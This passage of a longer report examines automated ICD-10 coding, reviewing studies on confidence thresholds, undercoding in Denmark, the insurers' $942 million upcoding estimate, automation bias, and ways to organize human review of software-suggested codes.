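*A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation* (Ning, Yu and Zhang, 2016) describes a program that compares each diagnosis with a national list of about 22,000 standard diagnoses. The program picks the code whose standard diagnoses are most similar and uses the similarity as its confidence score. On 16,330 diagnoses from a Chinese hospital, a threshold of 0.875 let the program code 79 percent by itself, with an F-score of 97 percent. The F-score on the remaining 21 percent was 69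 percent, so that group contained roughly three-quarters of the errors.

A year later, Chen, Lu and Li (2017) tried a similar method with a threshold of 0.803 in *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence*. Their program coded 82 percent of diagnoses with an F-score of 0.80, which they considered high enough to release the codes without review. They added that a threshold of 0.5 would release about 95 percent, but in their test on 1,000 hepatitis diagnoses, the F-score at that threshold was only 0.66.

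The two studies had similar thresholds and coverage but different error rates. Each diagnosis needed one code, so about one in 40 of the codes released in the first study was wrong, compared with about one in five in the second. If a wrong code cost $200, as in the earlier example, errors would cost about $5 per released code in the first study and $40 in the second, compared with an average of $11 for a review, including the coder's own mistakes. Both teams called their thresholds safe, but how strict a threshold is depends on the error rate its users will accept.

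### Three confidence levels in Liège

The university hospital in Liège, Belgium, has tested confidence levels on whole hospital stays. Heirman, Lambrecht and colleagues used software that the hospital develops jointly with Solventum, a US company (*The Use of EffectiveCAN with Confidence Levels for Automated ICD-10-CM/PCS Coding*, 2025). One of the researchers works for Solventum and another for the hospital.

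The test covered ambulatory stays, such as day surgery, in which the patient does not stay overnight. For each stay, the software had to identify the principal diagnosis and the main procedure. A separate program then derived the payment group. The developers trained the neural network on records from four hospitals, including about 175,000 stays in Liège, and tested it on 214 new stays from the hospital's routine work. The software gave each stay a high, medium or low confidence level, with high meaning that the stay was suitable for coding without review.

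| Confidence level | Share of stays | Stays (approximate) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 39 | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Medium | 16% | 34 | 54% | 59% | 56% |
| Low | 65% | 139 | 75% | 54% | 63% |

The medium group did worse than the low group, which should not happen if the confidence levels rank hospital stays correctly. This was partly because about 10 percent of the test records contained almost no text, for example only a placeholder. The software still gave a default code a moderate probability in several of these, so they landed in the medium group even though the codes were guesses. Without these records, the group's F1 was 74 percent. A simple check for empty notes before running the software would have caught the problem, but a hospital relying only on the confidence level would not have known to add one.

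The low group's precision of 75 percent also makes its results look better than they were. When many of a stay's codes have low confidence, the software suppresses its output, because correcting a poor list can take a coder longer than starting from scratch. Suppressed codes cannot count as wrong suggestions, which keeps precision fairly high, but they do count as missed codes, which helps explain why recall was only 54 percent.

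Thirty-nine stays are too few to support Heirman and colleagues' conclusion that the hospital could code the high-confidence stays automatically with little or no human intervention. If each stay had two codes, about six of the roughly 78 codes were wrong. By the method for upper limits described earlier, the true error rate could be as high as 15 percent. Even if none of the 78 had been wrong, the true rate could still have been as high as about 4 percent. If 8 percent of codes are wrong and the errors are independent, about 15 percent of stays with two codes have at least one error.

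The result is even less certain because the reference codes came from coders who saw the software's suggestions and then accepted, rejected or added to them. Any wrong suggestion a coder accepted counted as correct. This probably inflated the high group's measured accuracy most, since the software suppressed many of its suggestions in the low group and coders there had fewer to accept.

With the invented costs used earlier, reviewing the high-confidence codes would be cheaper than releasing them unreviewed if a wrong code costs $200, but not if it costs $50. The hospital's billing office would also want to know how often the payment group was right. It was right for about 75 percent of all stays, but Heirman and colleagues do not give the figure for the high-confidence group, the only one they propose to code automatically.

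Solventum keeps its method for setting the confidence levels secret. Heirman and colleagues disclose only that the method applies hospital-specific thresholds for coding performance and for the accuracy of the payment group. An outsider therefore can't tell what error rate the company was aiming for, or recalculate the levels for different costs. A hospital can audit the high-confidence stays without knowing the method.

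The same software has done better on Dutch records, according to figures that Heirman and colleagues mentioned but had not published. Its early results there were similar to those in Liège. After about a year of use, some 50 percent of cases were high confidence and another 25 percent medium, with a combined F1 above 90 percent. The software now adjusts its confidence levels according to what coders do with its suggestions. This feature, which the Liège test did not use, may well explain the improvement. But if coders often accept a wrong code, the software will presumably come to assign it higher confidence.

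### Codes that coders left out

In Liège, the reference codes may have been too similar to the software's. A Danish study from March 2026 found the opposite problem. Human coders had left out so many diagnoses that correct codes from the software counted as errors.

In *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives* (2026), Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues trained a model closely related to PLM-ICD on the hospital records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark from 2006 to 2016. They tested it on another 270,000 patients, mostly using three-character codes such as I50 for heart failure. Two of the researchers work for Corti, a company that sells coding software.

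In a study of Danish hospital records by Edin and colleagues, the software had a micro-F1 of 71.8 percent, and its codes matched the human ones exactly in 54.6 percent of cases. The study concludes that the software could automate about half of the coding. The match rate alone does not support that conclusion, because the software would also have to give the records it coded correctly higher confidence scores than the others, and the study reports no error rate for records above a threshold. The task was also easier than US hospital coding. The Danish records had about two codes each, compared with 14 in the US dataset MIMIC, and a version that assigned full-length codes matched the human ones in only 33 percent of cases.

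The software did much worse on codes that mostly appear as secondary diagnoses. To find out why, Edin and colleagues picked three such conditions and lowered the threshold to 0.05 for suicide-related behavior and 0.1 for the other two. For each condition, they then read 50 records in which the software had flagged it but the coders had not coded it.

| | Suicide-related behavior | Overweight and obesity | High blood pressure |
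|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a human code | 389 | 4,870 | 23,510 |
| Share of these found at the standard threshold | 21% | 53% | 61% |
| Share found at the lower threshold | 65% | 79% | 86% |
| Further cases that only the software found | 917 | 6,551 | 25,529 |
| Share of 50 such cases that the notes supported | 86% | 76% | 74% |

Judged by the human codes, the software appears very imprecise at the lower thresholds. For suicide-related behavior, it found about 250 of the coded cases and added 917 that the human coders had not coded, a precision of 21 percent. If 86 percent of those additions were right, precision was about 89 percent. The same calculation raises precision from 37 to 85 percent for overweight and from 44 to 85 percent for high blood pressure.

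These corrections are rough. Samples of 50 leave a margin of error of ten points or more, and the researchers read the notes using a tool that highlighted the words behind the software's decision, so their check was not independent of the software. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of correct additions, which is 76 to 86 percent in one place and 66 to 72 percent in another. Even at 66 percent, precision would be at least 73 percent for all three conditions.

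In the study, the software recognized phrases such as "suicide attempt" but gave the code a low score, apparently because coders had so often omitted it from the training records. The score was closer to the probability that a Danish coder would assign the code than to the probability that the patient had attempted suicide. A hospital that calibrates scores against its own past codes will reproduce any such omissions, and the calibration test will not reveal them.

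Lower thresholds for the neglected codes would help, but the right threshold has to be worked out for each one. Edin and colleagues point out that this requires reliable reference codes, which are missing, and that checking thousands of codes by hand after every retraining is impractical.

Human codes were unreliable in other ways too. Coders had often entered "unspecified" diabetes where the software chose type 1 or type 2. The notes named the type in 37 of 50 such records, usually once and deep in a long text. The researchers also checked 50 records where coders had assigned the heart failure code and the software gave it a low score. They found clear evidence of the condition in only 19. In the rest, the coders may have known something that nobody had written down, or the codes may have been wrong.

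An extra code can therefore be a mistake by the software, an omission by the coder, or a difference of opinion about what should be coded. The Danish check mostly established whether the notes mentioned the condition. The World Health Organization's rules call for coding conditions that affect how doctors manage the patient, and a passing mention of weight may not meet that standard.

Edin and colleagues suspect that money explains much of the undercoding. Danish hospitals are paid mainly for primary diagnoses and procedures, and receive nothing for coding suicide attempts. Medical secretaries did the coding until 2016, when busy doctors took over. US hospitals employ professional coders and can earn thousands of dollars for an extra secondary diagnosis.

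### The $942 million dispute

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published an estimate of $942 million in extra costs for hospital inpatients over two years. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that the association compared bills from 2024 and 2025 with those from 2023 and traced $653 million to secondary diagnoses. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of a partial blockage rose 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but blood transfusions did not.

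The association built on an analysis from March. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Many DRGs come in two or three versions, with higher payments for patients who have complications or other serious conditions. The analysts measured the share of admissions in the higher-paying versions, then calculated what insurers would have paid if that share had stayed the same. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, and insurers pay $15,000 for a complex one and $10,000 for a simple one. If the complex share rises from 50 to 55 percent, insurers pay an extra 50 × $5,000 = $250,000.

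This calculation treats every increase in the complex share as a change in coding, so the $250,000 would also include care for any patients who really were sicker. The analysts therefore looked for diagnoses that had become more common without an increase in treatment. Their main example in March was anemia from blood loss after childbirth.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
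|---|---|---|
| Anemia code, hospitals where it grew by over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anemia code, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Anemia codes tripled in three years at some hospitals and hardly changed at others, which almost certainly reflects a change in coding or note-taking. But the hospitals with the large increase had started at half the rate of the others. About half of the rise only brought them level, as would be expected if they had been missing cases. The rest of the rise took them well above the other hospitals.

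Transfusions are a weak test of whether the remaining diagnoses were real, since doctors treat milder anemia with iron or monitor it. US rules allow a hospital to report a secondary diagnosis if doctors evaluated, monitored or treated it, or if it lengthened the stay or required more nursing. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, a rebuttal of the anemia report, accuses the insurers who produced it of misunderstanding these rules and how DRGs work. An extra diagnosis raises the payment only if it moves the stay into a higher-paying version of its DRG.

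The best evidence of wrong codes is an audit that Wennberg and colleagues describe. One insurer examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anemia had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. Working with an obstetrician, the insurer found that fewer than 20 percent of the cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is strong evidence of miscoding at this hospital system, but the insurer had picked one of the most extreme examples in the country, had a financial interest in the result, and did not publish the number of cases or the criteria.

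Even these codes may have followed the coding rules. Under US guidelines, a coder assigns a diagnosis code because the doctor stated that the patient has the condition, whether or not the test results meet a particular definition. As with the pregnancy checkbox, a coder can follow the rules and still record a disease that the patient does not have. If an AI tool drafted a note with the wrong diagnosis and the doctor signed it, checking the code against the note would not reveal the error.

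None of this establishes how much of the increase came from AI. Wennberg and colleagues infer a link because the rise coincided with hospitals' adoption of AI tools and was concentrated in certain hospitals and diagnoses. They do not compare similar hospitals with and without the tools. They also cite studies that found the same kind of increase between 2012 and 2019, before generative AI. Crespin et al. (2024), in *Upcoding linked to up to two thirds of growth*, examined 38 million discharges in five states and linked up to two-thirds of the growth in the most intensive category to upcoding (billing for a more serious condition than the record supports). The association's Luke Chalker told CNBC that several factors contributed and that AI was "playing a role", according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

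Hospitals reply that their patients are older and sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the $942 million estimate, also points to changes in coding guidelines and to simpler cases moving to outpatient care, which leaves sicker patients in the hospital. It cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But the index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, so it also rises when hospitals add codes for the same patients. An aging population also can't explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals but not others.

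The association also argues that insurers do the same thing. Private Medicare plans receive more money for sicker members, and the fact sheet cites an official estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to them. Some insurers also use automated rules to cut hospitals' payments without reading the records. This is a reason to distrust both sides' figures, but it does not make the hospitals' codes more accurate.

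Software vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). The Danish findings make this plausible in principle, but US hospitals had probably missed fewer secondary diagnoses because they already had professional coders and a financial reason to look for them. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses were legitimate, while others made no difference to the patient's care. Muoio reports that Razia Hashmi, on the insurers' side, thinks upcoding is the more likely explanation.

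The $942 million figure is therefore evidence of more codes and higher payments. It does not show whether the extra codes were errors or made the coding more complete, though there were probably some of each. To tell them apart, independent coders and doctors would have to read a random sample of records from before and after hospitals adopted the tools, without knowing which codes the software had added.

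A review of automated coding should also look for unsupported codes that the software failed to remove. A tool that searches only for missing diagnoses that raise the payment can leave bills too high on average, even if every code it adds is correct, because the old errors in the hospital's favor remain. Software that searched equally hard for unsupported codes would lower some bills.

### What sellers of autonomous coding claim

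Vendors have more to gain from advertising higher revenue than from publishing error rates. Wennberg and colleagues quote one seller of coding software that promises a return, from the first day, of five dollars for every dollar spent. Another vendor claims its note-taking tool brings hospitals an extra $13,000 a year per clinician. Wrong codes and correct codes that were previously missed would both contribute to such figures.

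According to Pennic, AKASA, which sells the 90-second inpatient product mentioned earlier, had third parties run blinded comparisons in which its software matched or beat expert coders on the DRG, the principal diagnosis and other measures. Blinding would avoid the main weakness of the Liège test. However, Pennic's summary gives no error rate and does not name the evaluators. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts were right.

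AKASA describes its product as able to code complex stays in all specialties without human involvement, but the tests covered types of stays that make up 65 to 85 percent of inpatient volume. The remaining 15 to 35 percent may well include the hardest cases, and a hospital would need to know whether the software abstains on those and, if it does not, how accurate it is. AKASA also says that its models process about one in ten US inpatient discharges, but that figure does not measure autonomous coding. It appears to include the product's work before October, when it reviewed bills before hospitals sent them out.

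Independent evidence is very limited, as GAO found, and both the Liège and the Danish teams included employees of companies that sell coding software. Both studies did, however, publish enough detail for others to find their weaknesses. A hospital deciding whether to buy such software would learn more from a trial on its own records than from any of these results, provided that coders first code the trial records without seeing the software's answers.

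Hospitals' defense against the insurers also depends on people checking the codes. The American Hospital Association calls human validation "essential" to accurate coding, and an autonomous product removes that step. Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which makes AI software for healthcare administration, also opposes fully autonomous coding. She told CNBC that this is partly because a wrong diagnosis can end up in the patient's medical record.

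## What human review adds and where it fails

The cost formula used a fixed error rate for the human reviewer, which assumes that a coder judges a withheld record as she would without the software. Experiments with clinicians suggest that software changes how people judge a case. People often accept its suggestions even when they are wrong, and they may overlook more when it openly withholds one than they would working alone.

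### A withheld record in review

Suppose the software codes the heart failure and diabetes of the 74-year-old woman in the first example, but withholds a code for her breast cancer because it can't determine whether the cancer is current. The record goes into a queue for human review. When a coder opens it, the screen may show the discharge summary, the codes already assigned and a short list of candidate codes for the cancer. It may also highlight the phrases that support each candidate.

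A coder can often use information that the software lacks. Edin and colleagues give the example of uncertain diagnoses, which the ICD-10 guidelines require coders to code for inpatients but not outpatients. Their software had no information about the type of visit, but a coder can look it up.

A short list of suggested codes saves coders searching. The Danish software's ten highest-scoring codes for each record included 95.5 percent of the codes that people had assigned. But the records had only about two codes each, so most of the ten suggestions were wrong, and a coder who never looks beyond the list will miss the other 4.5 percent.

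Highlighted text can persuade a coder even if the code is wrong. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) distinguish highlights that reflect what drove the software's choice from highlights that people find convincing. A large language model's highlights agreed well with those of medical annotators, but the model received the code first and then looked for support. If given the code for active breast cancer, it could easily highlight "breast cancer 2015" in this woman's note. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) also warns that explanations can lead coders to trust the software too much.

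*MKE-Coder* (2025), a system for Chinese hospital records, shows evidence for each code it recommends. In one test, experienced coders rated this evidence, and the top rating, "fully supported", meant that a coder could trust the code without reading the rest of the record. This saves time, but the coder is then only approving the recommended codes and can't notice a diagnosis that the software missed or a later note that contradicts the evidence.

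If the record is unclear, the coder has to send the doctor a written query, citing the relevant findings, such as the weak left ventricle on the echocardiogram, and asking what type of heart failure the patient had. The doctor replies and amends the record, and the coder works from the amended text. The hospital usually can't send the bill until the doctor replies. A doctor is more likely to approve a diagnosis if it is the only one proposed, so it is safer to list every option the findings support, along with "other" and "unable to determine".

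Developers may use the final codes as training data, which can reinforce any wrong suggestions that coders accepted. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, call this a dangerous feedback loop. A hospital can limit it by recording whether the coder saw a suggestion before deciding and giving more weight in training to codes chosen without one.

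### How accurate people are on hard records

Records that are hard for software to code are often hard for people too. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) used the diagnosis lists from 100 outpatient letters at a hospital in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists independently coded entries from these lists in SNOMED CT, a detailed clinical vocabulary used in the British health service, and a commercial program coded them too. A panel of clinicians then agreed on the right codes for 102 entries.

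| Exact match with the panel | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 78% | 62% |
| Entries with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Entries with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |

An entry with several diagnoses counted as a match only if every code was right, so some drop in accuracy was inevitable. But if people got each of two codes right 88 percent of the time, independently, they would get both right in 77 percent of entries. They actually matched on only 21 percent of entries with several diagnoses, so these entries were probably harder in other ways. The 21 percent is a rough figure because, judging by the percentages, each person coded only 13 to 15 such entries. The panel also included the two rheumatologists and could see their original codes, which probably favored the people over the software.

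Many of the mismatches were small. The panel rated 98 percent of the people's codes and 88 percent of the software's as at least acceptable, though it did not judge them for a particular use. It found only one entry where the person's code was unacceptable and the software's was good, so the software would rarely have corrected a bad human code.

People seem especially likely to leave codes out. *Automated Billing Code Retrieval from MRI Scanner Log Data* reports 98.8 percent precision and 97.4 percent recall for the billing codes that technologists entered after MRI scans, because the technologists forgot codes more often than they added wrong ones. Errors were most common for neck scans, which needed six codes on average. Coding in Scotland is unusually accurate, with the main condition correct to four characters in 88.8 percent of cases in 2019–2020, but Dong and colleagues report undercoding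 there for around 20 percent of common conditions. A reviewer who looks only at the code in doubt will not find these omissions.

### Coders with and without suggestions

In three trials, coders worked both with and without suggestions from software. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, ran their trial online with 20 Swedish discharge summaries about digestive diseases. *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* describes a smaller test of a tool trained on records from a Taiwanese hospital. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, put three models into routine use in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and analyzed 10,688 records coded over 13 weeks.

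| Trial | Coders | Time with suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomutare and colleagues | 15 | Long notes: median fell from 270 to 122 seconds; short notes: no significant change | Long notes: 62% to 67%; short notes: 60% to 70%; neither significant |
| *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* | 8 | No significant change | Median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Dai and colleagues | 10 | Shorter with all three models | Described as maintained |

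The Scandinavian trial probably overstates the time saved on long notes. Nine people coded the long notes unaided and six coded them with the tool, then the groups switched for the short notes. Six of the nine were Norwegian, while five of the six were Swedish, and the notes were in Swedish. The mostly Swedish group was faster both times, once with the tool and once without. With the tool, the median time was 0.45 times the unaided time on long notes and 1.17 times on short ones. If the tool had the same effect on both, the difference between the groups cancels out:

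√(0.45 × 1.17) ≈ 0.73

That is a saving of about 27 percent. The tool may help more with long notes, as Chomutare and colleagues argue, but their design can't separate that effect from the difference between the groups.

In the smaller Taiwanese test, two of the eight coders scored lower with the tool, including the most accurate coder, whose F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.95. The coders worked without the tool first, so practice may explain some of the others' gains.

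In Kaohsiung, the share of records that coders processed with AI rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December. Most of the unaided records therefore came from early in the trial, and the coders may have become faster for reasons other than AI. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time but had an F1 of only 0.53 on the trial's records, while BioMistral scored 0.75 but saved less time, so time savings are poor evidence that the suggestions are good. Dai and colleagues report detailed accuracy figures for the models but do not compare the accuracy of the coders' work with and without AI.

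Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Neither Chomutare and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues report how often coders accepted wrong suggestions, although the Scandinavian tool logged every suggestion and what the coder did with it.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

Levy and colleagues tested for automation bias in a task similar to medical coding. Eighteen clinicians from nine US institutions each spent about eight hours marking the medical concepts in clinical notes and linking them to a vocabulary of more than 400,000 entries. The researchers varied how good the software's help was.

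When a clinician marked a phrase and the software offered ten labels for it, she usually noticed if none fitted and searched for a better one. But when she expected the right label to be on the list and it was missing, she tended to accept a poor substitute. A coder may make the same mistake with a common diagnosis, which the software normally gets right.

The software did more harm when it marked and labeled phrases itself, so that the clinician could accept each one with a click. Clinicians still corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly more likely to accept phrases that should not have been marked, and they added fewer concepts of their own. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough. Clinicians who were better at the task were no less prone to these errors, so a coding office can't solve the problem just by choosing its best coders as reviewers.

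Experiments in other areas of medicine have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Real software may be wrong less often and in less misleading ways, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary practice.

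A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice made wrong clinical judgments 26 percent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Good advice can still make a tool worthwhile overall. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6 percent. If errors were otherwise equally common, the alerts would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 40 percent of them were wrong:

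0.588 × (1 − w) = 0.866 × w, so w ≈ 0.40

A coding tool that shows suggestions on every record may well stay below such a limit, but a threshold sends reviewers the records the software most often gets wrong. In the invented risk–coverage table earlier, 70 percent of the codes scored below 0.50 were wrong, and showing those codes to a reviewer could easily do more harm than good.

In the prescribing experiment, when the system failed to give an alert it should have given, people also missed 28.7 percent more errors than those who had no alert system.

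### What clinicians do when the software abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested what people do when they are told that software is abstaining. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, 95 percent of whom practiced hospital medicine. Each received nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none of them. The clinicians judged how likely each cause was and decided whether to treat it (with antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, respectively). Like coding a hospital record, the task requires several yes-or-no decisions about one patient.

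The cases came from 45 real patients. At least four physicians had established the patients' diagnoses from the medical records. An AI model scored each patient for all three conditions, making 135 predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to select 28 predictions to withhold, of which about 25 were wrong. They included a few correct ones because a real system would also withhold some correct predictions. The other 107 predictions, which were never withheld, had an average accuracy of 91 percent.

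All clinicians did their first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 predictions. Three of the six cases contained at least one of the 28. Before starting, clinicians in the second group had to confirm that the message expressed no opinion about the diagnosis and that they should decide for themselves.

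These are the treatment decisions for the 28 conditions where the model was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Without AI, clinicians were right 62 percent of the time, so leaving these decisions to them did not guarantee a right answer. Their accuracy fell to 50 percent when they saw the AI's predictions, which were mostly wrong. With the predictions withheld, it was 55 percent, which was not significantly different from working without AI. The researchers compared both results with unaided work but not with each other, so the gain from 50 to 55 percent is less certain than the fall from 62 to 50.

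The gain came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. When the model withheld its prediction, clinicians failed to give 42 percent of needed treatments, a significant increase from 31 percent without AI. They also missed more diagnoses. Jabbour and colleagues point out that for these patients, leaving a condition untreated may be more dangerous than treating one they don't have.

They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite the instructions. Clinicians may also have focused on the conditions they saw predictions for because those came to mind more easily, an effect psychologists call availability bias.

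The numbers fit the first explanation well. When a patient had one of these conditions, a wrong prediction was one that rated it unlikely. Clinicians who saw such predictions missed 41 percent of the needed treatments, and those who saw "the model defers to you" missed 42 percent. The message therefore had about the same effect as an incorrect prediction that the condition was unlikely.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with such tools may not explain the difference. The experienced group was small and older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

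Another weakness of the design is that the three cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or haste in the later cases could explain part of the rise in missed treatments. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have ruled this out. The clinicians also knew that no real patient depended on their answers. More training might have helped them understand the message.

Nobody has shown that coders react the same way, but it is plausible. If the software fills in four codes and leaves a fifth question open, a coder may read the gap as "probably nothing to code" and move on. The prescribing experiment and Levy and colleagues' study also found that people overlooked more when the software failed to point something out. A clearer message, such as "breast cancer mentioned, current or past not determined", might help because the coder could see what still needs to be decided.

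### CoDoC and the choice of whether to show a suggestion

CoDoC (Complementarity Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from 2023, learns when to rely on an existing AI model's prediction about a medical image and when to leave the image to a clinician. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it bases this decision on the model's confidence score. Suppose that on past scans with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, clinicians were right 90 percent of the time and the model 70 percent. A system of this kind would leave scans in that range to clinicians. Where the model had the better record, it would use the model's answer, even if the score was not especially high.

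Jabbour and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used simulation to evaluate methods that defer some cases from software to people. They collect separate decisions from people and software, then calculate what would have happened if each case had gone to one or the other. This approach assumes that people decide as usual when they know the software has abstained. An earlier experiment on a wildlife conservation task found that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions, but participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. The finding may not apply to a medical record with some codes filled in and others missing.

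*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third choice, so the system can answer alone, send the case to an expert with the AI's guidance, or send it without guidance. The method works with a model that the hospital can't retrain, which is common with commercial software.

A coding office could make the same choice with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is right, a the chance that the coder ends up with a wrong code after seeing a wrong suggestion, and b the chance that she does so after seeing a right one. If she sees the suggestion, her error rate is (1 − p) × a + p × b. If her error rate without a suggestion is h₀, the office should show it only if:

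p > (a − h₀) ÷ (a − b)

With invented values of a = 0.50, b = 0.02 and h₀ = 0.15, the limit is 0.73, so the office should show suggestions that are more likely than that to be right and hide the rest. But if the coder makes more mistakes because she knows the software abstained, and h₀ rises to 0.25, the limit drops to 0.52. An office therefore has to measure h₀ on coders who know the software is part of the process.

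### Queues, fatigue and loss of skill

Improving accuracy can require sending a large number of cases to human reviewers. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021), software that predicted patients' other illnesses had an F1 of 0.70 on its own. To reach 0.82, the best method had to send 49 percent of patients to human experts.

The records left for human coders also take longer than average. Suppose 60 of every 100 records take five minutes each to code and the other 40 take 12 minutes, for a total of 780 minutes. If the software codes the 60 easy ones, coders still have 480 minutes of work, so the software saves 38 percent of their time rather than 60 percent. A hospital that cut its coding hours by 60 percent would have only 312 minutes of coding time for every 100 new records, and its backlog would grow by 14 difficult records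 per 100.

A coder in that position has a strong reason to accept the first plausible suggestion. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the evidence on time pressure ambiguous and notes that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's answer is hard to check. More time would therefore help only if coders used it to read the record.

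Working on mostly difficult records may also tire or bore coders. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld predictions (1.27 on a scale of 1 to 4) than when they worked without AI (1.17). New coders normally learn on simple records. If the software codes those, new coders start with the hard ones and may never learn to recognize when a routine code is wrong. In Kaohsiung, coders with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied with the AI tools than their senior colleagues were. Dai and colleagues suggest that junior coders may have been unsure how to check the tools' suggestions.

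### Ways to organize review

An office can change what coders see, how many people code a record, how it tests them and who gets which records.

| Design | What the office does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blind coding first | The coder enters her codes before seeing the software's | Most of the time saved by suggestions |
| Double coding | Two people code independently and a third settles differences | At least twice the labor |
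| Seeded errors | The office adds known mistakes to see who catches them | Preparing the errors and removing them afterward |
| Routing by complexity | Difficult records go to experienced or specialist coders | Less variety of work, and poorer coding if the routing is wrong |

Blind coding gives the most direct protection against automation bias, and against omissions if the coder codes the whole record. It also lets the office measure the bias by counting how often a coder changes a right code to a wrong one after seeing the software's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this measure, which requires knowing the coder's initial judgment. Blind coding makes the most sense for withheld records, where the suggestions are least reliable, and for a small sample of the others.

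Double coding is most useful for complex entries, but these also take the most work. In Salford, the two rheumatologists chose exactly the same codes for 82 percent of entries with one diagnosis but only 8 percent of those with several, so a third person would have had to settle nearly all of the complex entries. Agreement does not prove that a code is right, because two coders can make the same mistake, especially if both have seen the same suggestion.

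An office can seed errors among the software's suggestions to test whether coders are still checking them. If a coder accepts 10 of 50 seeded errors, her estimated rate of accepting wrong suggestions is 20 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent. The errors have to resemble the software's real ones, such as a code for active cancer in a patient who has recovered, because coders will catch absurd codes even if they are barely paying attention. The office should also delete some correct suggestions to find out whether coders notice what is missing. It has to correct all the altered records before anyone uses them.

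Lausanne University Hospital has worked on routing records by complexity. *An End-to-End Natural Language Processing Application for Prediction of Medical Case Coding* (Xu, Maccari and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained on the hospital coders' ratings of about 2,000 cases to predict how complex a case is before anyone codes it. Two experts rated 62 test cases on a scale of 1 to 4. They gave the same rating to 66 percent of the cases, and the software matched their average rating on 61 percent.

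On a larger test of 309 cases, the software separated simple from complex cases with 71 percent accuracy. Labeling every case simple would have been more accurate, since 84 percent of them were simple, but it would have sent no complex cases to a specialist. The software did find some of these. Xu and colleagues had not yet measured whether routing improved the codes.

The hospital plans to put half of all cases into a common pool instead of giving specialist teams only specialist work, partly to keep coders from getting bored or losing their knowledge of general coding. Xu and colleagues also warn that sending complex cases to senior coders could make the coding of simpler cases worse, so they want senior coders to keep doing some simpler ones.

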